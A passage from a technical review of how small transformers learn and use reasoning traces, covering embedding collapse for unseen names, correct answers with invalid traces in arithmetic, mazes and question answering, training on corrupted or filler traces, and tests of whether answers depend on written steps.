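The other problem is that training makes the vectors of unseen tokens alike. Consider two such tokens, i and j, and a training step with learning rate η. The step also applies weight decay, which shrinks every vector slightly, with strength λ. Averaged over the training examples, the difference between the two vectors changes as follows:

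Wⱼ′ − Wᵢ′ = (1 − λη)(Wⱼ − Wᵢ) − η · average of [(pⱼ − pᵢ) φ]

If the two vectors are close, the model gives the tokens almost the same probability, so the last term is small. Lazić and colleagues use this to prove a contraction lemma. If φ is never longer than r, and p is the highest probability that the model gives either token on any training example, then

‖Wⱼ′ − Wᵢ′‖ ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) ‖Wⱼ − Wᵢ‖

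The distance between the vectors shrinks at every step once r²p is less than λ. A model that fits its training data well gives unseen tokens probabilities close to zero, so r²p eventually falls below λ. The limit on the length of φ is realistic because many transformers rescale φ just before the prediction, using layer normalisation.

The last term pushes down more strongly on whichever of the two tokens has the higher score, which brings them closer together unless the learning rate is very large. The lemma is conservative because it treats this term as if it might push the vectors apart. The term's effect may help explain why Lazić and colleagues saw some collapse even without weight decay.

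With λ = 0.001 and a peak learning rate η of 0.0001, as in the main experiments, the weight decay factor 1 − λη would remove only about 0.5% of the distance between unseen tokens' vectors over all 50,000 training steps. The shared downward push probably matters more. The lemma assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, which scales up small updates, so the weak push on unseen tokens can move their vectors a long way in nearly the same direction. The vectors then become similar even if the distance between them hardly shrinks.

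Land and Bartolo (2024) had already described this shared direction in *Fishing for Magikarp* and used it to detect tokens that a model has barely seen in training. They averaged the output vectors of tokens known to be unused and looked for other tokens whose vectors pointed the same way. They then tested these candidates with prompts that would make a model very likely to write an ordinary token, and confirmed those to which the model still gave a probability below 1%. In Google's Gemma 2B, they confirmed 3,161 of the 5,117 candidates.

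Lazić and colleagues' models use the same vectors to read tokens as to write them, so the collapse of the vectors for unseen names affects both reading and writing. If U and V are two unseen names, the model can hardly tell "if U then V" from "if V then U".

### What each repair fixes

Lazić and colleagues tested several remedies, using between 150 and 9,600 different names in the training data. They evaluated each model on 2,048 problems in which either the query's name alone or every name was unseen.

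Copy attention gives the model a direct way to repeat a token from the question. Extra attention units attend to positions in the text so far and add the original vectors of the tokens there to φ just before the prediction. If the units attend to U, they add a multiple of W_U, which raises the score of U by a multiple of W_U · W_U. Other tokens' scores barely change if their vectors are roughly perpendicular to W_U. If the vectors of U and V are almost the same, both scores rise by nearly the same amount.

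| Change | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Copy attention | The model can write a name that training taught it to avoid | Collapsed vectors, so several unseen names remain hard to tell apart |
| More names in training | The model relies less on particular names | Collapsed vectors, unless combined with freezing or resetting |
| Freezing all token vectors at their random starting values | The vectors stay distinct | Worse predictions on ordinary text |
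| Resetting the vectors to random values every 100 steps | The vectors stay distinct, and the model can't store information in them | Needs many names, copy attention or both |

Copy attention worked well with 9,600 names in the training data when the query was the only unseen name. With 600 or 2,400 names, the models learned to copy the unseen name early in training but later lost the ability. Copy attention failed at all three sizes when every name was unseen.

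With frozen vectors, all the models could handle unseen names, and those with copy attention were more accurate or needed fewer names. But in a separate test on web text, freezing made models considerably worse at predicting the next token, because they could no longer learn that some words have related meanings. Copy attention slightly improved next-token prediction, especially in small models.

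Resetting the vectors for only the first 10,000 of the 50,000 training steps is a compromise that lets the model learn useful vectors afterward. Once the resets stopped, performance on unseen names collapsed in models without copy attention, while models with it continued to do well except with the smallest set of names. The vectors for unseen names became similar again, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The copying units seem to have focused sharply enough to use the small differences that remained.

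Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, change the architecture so that names cannot affect the reasoning. The model processes one copy of the question for each name. In the copy for D, for example, a special marker stands for D and the same placeholder stands for every other name. All the copies go through the same layers and exchange information along the way. Renaming the propositions only changes which copy belongs to which name. If f is the renaming and M the model, they prove that

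M(f(x)) = f(M(x))

so the output for a renamed question is the original output with the names changed. This also holds for names that the model has never seen.

This method takes more computation, since a question with 30 propositions needs 30 copies. Işık and Li tested the model on other logic tasks, such as finding truth values that satisfy a formula, but not on forward-chaining traces. Their guarantee also covers only consistency, so a model of this kind could still miss a deduction, though it would then miss it under every choice of names.

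They also use a measure that works for any model. They rename a problem in n ways, translate the outputs back to the original names and count the number u of different results. The score is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1). For example, if ten renamings gave three different traces, the score would be 1 − 2/9, or about 0.78. Combined with the checker, this measure could separate errors that depend on the names from errors in applying the rules.

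### The same effect in Gemma 3

Gemma 3 1B needed about 5,000 fine-tuning steps to reach 90% accuracy when the names were unused reserved tokens, but under 500 when they were adjectives or letters. The reserved tokens' vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.09 for a random sample of ordinary tokens. This collapse may also explain the slower training, since the model had to learn to tell the reserved names apart as well as how to apply the rules.

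The model had also already learned to read and write the adjectives and letters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of collapse. Giving the reserved tokens distinct random vectors before fine-tuning would help separate the two explanations. The effect may also be smaller in larger models. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the mean similarity of the reserved tokens was only 0.24, compared with 0.01 for ordinary tokens, but Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned only the smallest model.

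### Names made of several tokens

Building names from familiar tokens avoids collapse because the model has a well-trained vector for every part. Lazić and colleagues tested this with invented words in which each letter was a token. Models performed well on new names of the lengths they had trained on, but were less accurate on names even one letter longer.

Models trained on names of up to two or three letters tended to cut longer names short. Those trained on names of up to four or five letters made this mistake less often but did worse when the query began with the same letters as another name. Some models trained on longer names also got stuck repeating a set of names.

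Cutting a name short can make a model wrongly answer yes, whereas the models that could not write an unseen query mostly answered no when they were wrong. Suppose that in the running example D is named "abc" and F is named "ab". A model that writes only the first two letters of a name turns "if C then abc" into "if C then ab", derives "ab" and answers yes to the query F. The checker would reject the shortened rule, but the trace would look like a valid proof to a reader who had not seen the question.

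## Correct answers with invalid traces, and training on corrupted traces

An invalid trace can still end in the right answer. Researchers have measured how often this happens in arithmetic and in mazes, where a program can check every step, as in forward chaining. Some have also trained models on deliberately wrong traces to find out whether correct answers require correct steps. The results conflict. In mazes, training on traces from unrelated problems worked about as well as training on correct ones, and sometimes much better, but in arithmetic it worked worse than training with no traces at all.

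### Arithmetic with checkable steps

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a generator of artificial school-maths problems that Tian Ye and colleagues had built to study reasoning. Each problem describes how some quantities depend on others and asks for one of them. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so numbers wrap round after 22. Reworded slightly, one problem reads:

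- Each manatee has 18 ilea.
- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.
- How many organs does each salt marsh have?

The training trace computes one quantity per step and gives each a letter:

1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21
3. Glands per manatee: Q = A = 21
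4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 21 × 16 = 14

Each step uses only quantities already known, just as forward chaining applies only rules whose premises are known. The trace leaves out the walruses because the answer doesn't need them, so it is more like a proof trimmed to its necessary steps than a full forward-chaining run.

A trace passes the checker if every step uses exactly the inputs that the problem prescribes, the arithmetic is correct, no letters are undefined, and the last step computes the quantity in the question. The checker does not check how a step combines its inputs, so a few traces pass but still give a wrong answer.

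Puduppully and colleagues trained a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters from scratch on only valid traces, for problems with up to 15 operations (the example has five). They then tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty. The table gives percentages calculated from their counts.

| Operations | Right answers | Invalid traces | Right after a valid trace | Right after an invalid trace | Right answers that had an invalid trace |
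|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 99.5 | 40.8 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 19.8 | 96.0 | 31.6 | 7.5 |
| 23 | 58.0 | 57.6 | 93.7 | 31.8 | 31.6 |

At 23 operations, the model gave 2,376 right answers, of which 750 (31.6%) followed an invalid trace. Of those 750 traces, 384 (51.2%) were well formed, defined every letter and had correct arithmetic, so they passed every check that uses the trace alone. Their faults could be found only by comparing them with the problem. Nearly all the other invalid traces failed to parse, and none contained an arithmetic error.

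The rise from 0.5% to 31.6% seems to come from an increase in invalid traces rather than a weaker link between answers and traces on harder problems. An invalid trace led to a right answer about a third of the time at both 20 and 23 operations, while the number of invalid traces almost tripled. (The figure for 15 operations rests on only 49 invalid traces.) A right answer therefore became weak evidence that the trace was valid, though valid traces still strongly predicted right answers.

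### How a right answer survives a wrong step

A third is still far more than luck would produce. A random guess is right about 4% of the time, and a model that always answered 0 would score about 15%, because one zero can spread through a chain of multiplications. Puduppully and colleagues traced how the answer survived in the 384 cases that passed the surface checks:

| What happened | Traces |
|---|---|
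| The wrong input, or the result of using it, had the same value as the right one | 234 |
| A later step multiplied the wrong value by zero | 119 |
| The wrong value reached the last step, but the answer came out right anyway | 20 |
| No later step used the wrong value | 4 |
| Other mismatches, such as a quantity that is not in the problem | 7 |

In one example, the problem sets a quantity to 7 more than the number of an owl's organs. The model instead added 7 to the number of the owl's cells, but got the same result because both numbers were 0. Similarly, in the running example, a model could write "if A then C" in place of "if A and B then C". That rule is invented, but C still follows from the real rule because B is a fact.

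In most of these cases the faulty steps still imply the stated answer, and the model may well have computed the answer from them. A correct answer with an invalid trace is therefore poor evidence that the model reached the answer some other way. Puduppully and colleagues state that their experiments do not measure whether the trace records the computation that produced the answer.

The 31.6% figure also depends on how good the model is. A second run of the same training scored only 47.3% at 23 operations, although the same share of its right answers, about 68%, had valid traces. Ye and colleagues reported a much stronger model, which gave a right answer with a valid trace on 76.8% of these problems, compared with 39.7% here. If a third of that model's remaining traces also led to right answers, only about 9% of its right answers would have an invalid trace.

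### Which steps the model writes

Models trained on iGSM rarely compute a quantity that the question does not need, and Ye and colleagues took this as a sign of planning. But the training traces never contain unneeded steps, so the models could be imitating the traces.

Puduppully and colleagues therefore trained a model on traces that compute every quantity in the problem, in any workable order. On 15-operation problems, 40.2% of its traces had no unneeded steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model. Most of that 40.2% was unavoidable, because 37.8% of the problems contained no unneeded quantities.

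These longer traces are the closest in the study to a whole forward-chaining run. The model trained on them was less accurate than one trained on trimmed traces at 15 operations (86.5% against 98.8%) but, unexpectedly, more accurate at 23 (68.7% against 58.0%). Accuracy at 23 operations varies by about ten points between training runs, but a second model trained on the longer traces scored 67.0%, and none of the three models trained on trimmed traces scored above 58.5%. One likely reason for the advantage at 23 operations is that, with longer traces in training, the harder problems went less far beyond the lengths the model had seen.

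In every training problem, the question is about the final quantity in the chain of dependencies, the one on which nothing else depends. A model that always computes to the end of the chain will therefore appear to select only what the question needs. In another experiment, Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same text. The share of correct answers with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7% at 20 operations, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in larger problems with more irrelevant sentences. Most of the unneeded quantities were steps toward the original final quantity.

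They conclude that minimality reflects how the questions are posed, and that the standard test cannot distinguish it from planning. On the new questions, the model occasionally followed a habit left over from training, but it usually adapted to the question. Even in the larger problems, about 90% of the traces behind correct answers contained nothing unnecessary. A Horn-rule dataset would have the same weakness if its query were always the last proposition that forward chaining derives.

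### Swapped and shuffled traces in arithmetic

To test whether the content of the traces matters, Puduppully and colleagues trained the same kind of model on swapped traces, pairing each problem and its correct answer with a trace from a different problem. The model never wrote a valid trace. Asked how many bones a shark has, it wrote three steps about canned peas and canned broth and then gave the right answer, 11. It wrote almost the same three steps for a question about newts and skinks, and answered that correctly too.

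They also trained models on shuffled traces, in which the tokens of the first few sentences are in random order and the remaining sentences are intact. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
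| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| First 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| All shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The 81.7% accuracy with irrelevant traces is partly due to easy problems. Nearly half of the problems in that column have four operations or fewer, and the model trained without traces answered all of those correctly, so they need no written steps. On problems with ten operations, that model scored 58.2%, while the model trained on swapped traces scored 36.6%. Swapped traces brought no clear benefit at any length. Beyond 15 operations, both models scored close to the 15% that comes from always answering 0. Choosing swapped traces with the right number of operations made almost no difference.

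Shuffling a tenth of the sentences, by contrast, did not reduce answer accuracy, even though no trace from that model passed the checker. The change is mild, because a 23-operation trace then has at most three shuffled sentences. A model that can solve four-operation problems without writing out any steps can probably work out the first two or three quantities internally.

One trace from the model trained with 30% shuffling supports this. It opens with an unreadable block, and the readable sentences that follow use the letters B and K with the values 13 and 22. No readable sentence defines these two quantities, but their values are correct, so the model had evidently worked them out before using them. The checker rejects the whole trace, although most of it is a sound derivation.

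Shuffling 30% of the sentences in the trace lowered accuracy on 15-operation problems by 24 points, though it was still three times as high as with no trace. With 75% or more of the sentences shuffled, the models mostly failed to finish their output on problems harder than those in training.

Trained models can also answer correctly from disordered traces. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models given chains written by frontier models, with all the prose removed and the lines in arbitrary order, still reached 83% accuracy. However, the models needed the numbers and the explicit answer, so they may have been finding the answer in the text instead of following the reasoning.

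### Search traces in mazes

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, had earlier obtained a very different result with swapped traces. Their models had to find a path between two cells of a 30 × 30 grid with walls. The training traces record runs of A*, which keeps an open list of cells it has found but not yet explored. At each step it takes the open cell with the smallest value of

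f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start and h estimates the moves still needed. Here h is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. A* closes that cell, adds its free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal. The trace records every cell that A* opens or closes, with its coordinates and both costs.

The checker replays these operations and rejects a trace that enters a wall, opens a cell that isn't a neighbour of the last closed one, or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace if the final path differs from the one the search implies, so a trace counts as "valid" here only if it agrees with the answer. The answer counts as correct if the path is legal and reaches the goal, even if it is not the shortest.

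The models use the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but a smaller vocabulary reduces them to about 380 million parameters. Valmeekam and colleagues trained each model from scratch on 500,000 mazes, either Wilson mazes, which have no loops, or mazes with randomly placed walls. The test also includes Kruskal and depth-first mazes, which have no loops, and cave-like mazes made by a random "drunkard's walk". Each column heading in the table gives the type of maze and the kind of trace used in training. The cells give the percentage of correct paths and, in brackets, the percentage of those paths that had a valid trace. Models trained on swapped traces never produced a valid one.

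| Test mazes | Wilson, no traces | Wilson, correct | Wilson, swapped | Random walls, correct | Random walls, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 |
| Drunkard | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 |

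The figures in brackets show much the same pattern as the arithmetic. Most correct paths had a valid trace, but the share fell as the searches grew longer. Another model, trained on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, found 67.8% of paths in that range, and 87.9% of those had valid traces. For searches of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found only 16.2% of paths, and 51.8% of those had valid traces.

Surprisingly, swapped traces worked about as well as correct traces for the Wilson model and far better for the model trained on random walls. In mazes of its own type, the random-wall model found 89.1% of paths when trained on swapped traces and 56.2% when trained on correct ones. A repeat with different starting weights gave 86.8% and 64.9%.

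Valmeekam and colleagues also trained on mixtures of correct and swapped traces, using 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy fell to 64.7% with a quarter of the traces swapped and 60.0% with three quarters swapped. When all the traces were swapped, it recovered to at least the level reached with correct traces. They infer that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. This makes sense, because a model trained on a mixture can't rely on the trace or safely ignore it.

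### Reinforcement learning and trace length

Further training with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Vompa and Tammet also used, improved accuracy on familiar mazes whether or not the original traces had been correct. Its effect on trace validity varied. For the Wilson model trained on correct traces, accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and about 98% of its correct paths still had valid traces. The random-walls model's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

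New correct paths with invalid traces explain only part of that fall. Correct paths with valid traces also dropped from about 46% to 39% of all test mazes. Across all five test sets, the model closed cells that weren't on the open list in 40% of its traces, up from 18%. The accuracy of the model trained on swapped Wilson traces rose to 99.5%, while the validity of its traces stayed at zero.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested whether a long trace is a sign that a model is working harder on a harder problem, as some researchers assume. They compared the length of each model-written trace with the length of A*'s own run. For the Wilson model, the rank correlation between the two was 0.98 on Wilson mazes but 0.02 on mazes with random walls. The same model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no maze, and often kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens.

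Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the match on Wilson mazes is an artefact of the training data. One would also expect this match if the model had learned to imitate A* only on such mazes. Either way, a very long trace may only mean that the problem is unfamiliar.

### Why swapped traces helped in one study and hurt in the other

Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the two studies made their test problems unfamiliar in different ways. The new mazes have a different layout but the same size, whereas the harder arithmetic needs more operations in sequence. A swapped trace cannot hold intermediate results, so the model is limited to what it can compute inside its layers. Giving longer searches to a maze model trained on swapped traces would test this explanation, but Valmeekam and colleagues report the length test only for correct traces.

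This explanation accounts for the failure on longer problems, but not for the harm that swapped traces did in arithmetic within the training range. The form of the answer may also matter. An arithmetic answer is a single number that the model has to produce all at once, whereas a maze path is a long sequence of cells, and the model can read each cell it has written before choosing the next. A maze model can therefore do much of its step-by-step work in the answer, even after an irrelevant trace.

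Training on correct traces also worked much less well in the mazes than in arithmetic, where it gave almost perfect accuracy within the training range and left swapped traces no room to do better. An A* trace runs to thousands of tokens and contains exact costs for every cell, so the model has many chances to make a mistake. Across the five test sets, 36% of the traces from the Wilson model trained on correct traces were malformed, compared with 10% for the Wilson model trained on swapped traces. For the random-walls models, the figures were 31% and 4%. A model trained on swapped traces only has to write a plausible search, which is easier than carrying out the right one. *Boule or Baguette?* found a similar penalty for long traces.

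None of this explains why the maze model trained without traces did so badly, with only 10.0% on Wilson mazes. Swapped traces may have taught the models basic facts about grids, such as which cells are neighbours, that they failed to learn from paths alone. Valmeekam and colleagues' own test with a pretrained model fits this idea. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A* traces written in English, and obtained these accuracies:

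| Training traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They describe these results as largely consistent with their main experiment, but the ranking is much closer to the one in arithmetic. Correct traces beat swapped ones on all five types of maze, and swapped traces did worse than no traces on four of them. The claim that irrelevant traces are as good as correct ones therefore holds for these models when trained from scratch on mazes, but there is little evidence for it elsewhere.

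### Dots in place of steps

Unlike swapped traces, which are still meaningful text, filler traces replace the content, usually with dots. They test whether a model benefits just from having more tokens before its answer. Extra tokens give a transformer more positions to compute in, but a dot cannot carry an intermediate result to later tokens. According to Puduppully and colleagues' survey of earlier work, filler tokens have nearly matched written reasoning on a task that splits into parallel parts, but they do not seem to replace steps that depend on one another.

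Valle and Reid (2026), in *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers*, tried this with models of about one million parameters. The input is a string of 32 pairs of nested brackets. One task is to find the path of opening brackets that leads to the most deeply nested pair. Another is to find the largest group of neighbouring pairs that have nothing inside them. The traces repeatedly delete brackets that cannot belong to the answer until only the answer is left.

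They trained the models on some depths or group sizes and tested them on others. With the middle of the range held out, accuracy averaged over ten runs was as follows:

| Task | Real traces | No traces | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest path | 98.0 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| Largest group | 97.1 | 85.8 | 29.1 |

Valle and Reid conclude that the gain comes from the content of the traces, not the additional tokens. The comparison supports that, but the dots also made the models much worse than models with no trace, on both tasks and for every choice of held-out depths or sizes. One possible reason is that the model has the new task of writing a suitable number of dots before it can answer, and doing so produces nothing useful. The effect of the content is therefore better judged against the models without traces, which trailed the models with traces by 17.5 and 11.3 points.

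Real traces also lowered accuracy when the smallest depths were held out of training. Models trained with traces found 21.6% of the deepest paths, compared with 39.6% for models trained without them. A string with shallow nesting needs more deletions before a single path is left, so the test traces were much longer than any in training.

### Wrong traces in question answering

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, ran a similar test on questions about short texts, using pretrained models. Each trace has only two steps, which name the type of question and quote the relevant fact. One question asks where a man worked while he was at Haigazian University in 1965–66. The correct trace identifies the relation as "during" and quotes the fact that he worked for the History Museum of Armenia from 1964 to 1975. The incorrect trace gives a different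 relation and an irrelevant fact, but the training example still ends with the right answer.

| Dataset | Model | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
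| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

No kind of training was consistently best. Training on correct traces gave better results than training on incorrect ones in four of the seven rows and worse results in three. In most rows, training without traces did about as well as the better of the two. These questions mostly require looking up a fact or two, which a model can do without written steps, so they resemble the short arithmetic problems more than the long ones.

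The models trained on incorrect traces also wrote better traces than their training suggests. On CoTemp QA, the two smaller models quoted the right fact in 57% and 74% of cases. On MARCO, the models trained on incorrect traces quoted the right fact more often than those trained on correct traces. The "incorrect" traces were therefore often partly correct, and may have helped for that reason. bAbI was the only dataset on which these models never found the right facts. There, the Llama model scored 8 points lower than when trained on correct traces, while the Qwen model scored slightly higher.

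Models trained on correct traces still often gave right answers after wrong traces. On bAbI, the small Llama model did this for 71.5% of the questions, and gave a right answer after a correct trace for only 22.6%. These questions typically need about three supporting facts, and the model seldom found them all.

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the correctness of a trace is statistically independent of the correctness of its answer in models trained on incorrect traces. They found no significant link and concluded that the two are independent. A non-significant result cannot establish independence, and we would expect a weak link anyway after training that pairs wrong traces with right answers.

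### Training effects and the missing test on Horn rules

All these experiments with corrupted traces compare models that were trained differently. They show which traces help a model learn to give right answers, but not whether a trained model uses the trace it writes. Testing that would require changing the trace and checking whether the answer changes. None of the studies does this, so none measures causal dependence or faithfulness. A model trained on swapped traces cannot be deriving its answer from unrelated steps about canned peas, but it might still need to write them, because in its training data an answer never came directly after the question.

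No published study appears to have trained a model on swapped, shuffled or filler traces for Horn-rule problems. Vompa and Tammet, whose work comes closest, used only valid traces. Others have scored answers and proofs separately on problems with facts and rules. *PRover* (2020) reports exactly correct proofs for 87% of questions overall but only 65% at depth 5, where the system still got about six of every seven proof links right. When the proof was correct, the answer almost always was too. *ProofWriter* (2020) improved proof accuracy by 9 percentage points over *PRover*, although both systems' answers were almost perfect. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports how many right answers came with a proof that passed formal verification. All three studies tested systems trained to produce correct proofs.

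A swapped-trace test on Horn rules would be easy to run, since the generator already supplies a trace for every problem. The results would need careful interpretation, because the answer is only yes or no and an invalid trace can lead to the right one by luck. Suppose that 20% of traces are invalid and that every valid trace leads to a right answer. If half of the invalid traces also lead to right answers, they account for 10 of every 90 right answers, or 11%. If only a third did, as in iGSM, the figure would be about 8%. The same rate of invalid traces would therefore produce a higher percentage of right answers with invalid traces on Horn rules.

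The choice of problem depth would matter even more. Vompa and Tammet's deepest models answer problems up to depth 6 almost perfectly without a trace, so swapped traces might do little damage there, as they did on short arithmetic problems. A fair test would need problems too deep for the model to answer directly, so that correct steps could help.

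## Testing whether the answer depends on the written steps

Researchers can test whether a trained model uses its trace by altering the text the model reads before answering, without changing the model. On a forward-chaining problem, they can work out beforehand what a model that relied on its steps would answer, so the results are easier to interpret than on ordinary questions.

### Editing one step

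For the query F, a correct trace derives C and D and answers no. Suppose an experimenter keeps the first three lines, replaces "New fact: C" with "New fact: E", and lets the model continue from here:

```
Facts: A B.
If A and B then C.
New fact: E.
```

A model that relies on its text adds E to its list of facts, applies "if E then F" and answers yes. (It may derive C and D as well, but that makes no difference.) A model that recomputes the answer from the question answers no. The text it writes in between helps to explain the answer:

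| Continuation | Answer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Facts: A B E. If E then F. New fact: F. Facts: A B E F. | yes | The later steps and the answer both follow the edited line |
| Facts: A B E. If E then F. New fact: F. Facts: A B E F. | no | The later steps follow the edited line, but the answer comes from somewhere else |
| Facts: A B C. If C then D. New fact: D. Facts: A B C D. | no | The model has repaired the edit |
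| Facts: A B E. | no | Unclear |

If the model repairs the trace, the test doesn't settle whether the answer depends on the written steps, because the model may take its answer from the repaired text. The experimenter can prevent repairs by also writing the lines that follow from E, up to "Facts: A B E F", leaving the model to supply only the answer. This narrower test shows whether the model takes its answer from the last list, but not whether it uses earlier steps to write later ones.

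In the table's last row, the model may have recomputed the answer, or the edit may have disrupted its processing. In the training data, a new fact always matched the rule above it, and the edit broke that pattern. The experimenter can avoid this mismatch by using a correct trace for a slightly different question. If the question had contained "if A and B then E" instead of "if A and B then C", a correct trace would have derived E and then F. When that trace follows the original question, every line looks like ordinary training text, and the trace is wrong only for this question.

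The choice of query matters too. If the query is D, replacing C with E should not change the answer, even if the model relies entirely on its text. The rule "if A and B then C" still applies to the list A, B, E, so the model would derive C again, then D, and answer yes. Forward chaining only adds facts, so it can restore a deleted fact but never removes an invented one. Inventing a fact is therefore informative only when the correct answer is no.

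Yes/no answers create a further problem, because if an edit left the model guessing, it would switch its answer about half the time. A harmless edit, such as listing the facts in a different order, would show how often the model switches merely because the text has changed.

### Cutting, rewording and replacing the trace

The other common tests change more of the text. The table shows what each result can support.

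| Test | If the answer changes | If the answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Truncation:** cut the trace short and ask for the answer at once | The model needed the missing text, or the broken format disrupted it | The remaining text was enough, or the model answered from the question |
| **Editing:** change a step and let the model continue | The model used the step, provided the new answer is the one the edit implies | The model ignored the edit, repaired it or had another route to the answer |
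| **Paraphrase:** reword the steps but keep their meaning | The wording carried information, or the model is sensitive to style | The wording did not matter, though the meaning may not have mattered either |
| **Filler:** replace the trace with dots | The model needed the content, or the dots disrupted it | The model could answer without the content |

Truncation is most useful for the queries where inventing a fact is uninformative. Suppose the model has to answer after each list of facts, and answers yes only if the list contains the query. For D, it answers no after "A B" and "A B C", then yes after "A B C D". For F, it answers no every time, so truncation can't distinguish it from a model that ignores the trace and works out the right answer from the question.

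Even for D, the result may be ambiguous. After "A B C", a model needs only one more rule to reach D and could apply it internally, so a yes at that point would not show that the first derivation was useless.

### The experiments of Lanham and colleagues

Several of these tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with 100 traces for each question. The traces averaged four sentences.

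For truncation, they cut each trace at every sentence boundary, including before the first sentence, and recorded how often the model still gave its original answer. They summarised the results as the area over the curve, which is roughly the average share of answers that changed. For editing, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. In one example, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The edit changed 24% to 20%, and the model then calculated 6% instead of 7.2%. Since 6% was not an option, it chose 4.67%.

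| Questions | Truncation score | Mistake score | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
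| ARC Challenge (science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy (science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

Lanham and colleagues point out that the scores are only weakly related to how much the trace improves accuracy. On LogiQA, the trace changed many answers but barely improved accuracy, evidently because it introduced about as many errors as it corrected. An answer can therefore depend on the trace even when the trace doesn't improve accuracy.

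The scores follow the accuracy without a trace more closely, partly because two sets of mostly correct answers must largely match. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without a trace, so at least 92% of its answers had to be the same in both conditions. A low truncation score on easy questions shows that the model can answer correctly without the trace, but not that it ignores the trace when it has one.

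With dots in place of the trace, the model was no more accurate than with no trace, so the extra tokens alone did not explain the benefit. Paraphrasing left accuracy almost unchanged, which counts against the idea that the model hides useful information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased only the beginning of each trace and let the model write the rest. The last sentences nearly always state the answer, so paraphrasing the whole trace would have revealed it.

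Another test compared models of different sizes by how often writing a trace changed their answers. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, models changed their answers less often when they were larger or the sums were easier. This fits the results on direct answering, since a model that can solve a problem internally needs written steps less.

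Lanham and colleagues did not treat any one test as proof of faithfulness. Each test can rule out one way of being unfaithful, and they had no independent knowledge of the model's internal reasoning to check the results against.

### Answers that change for the wrong reason

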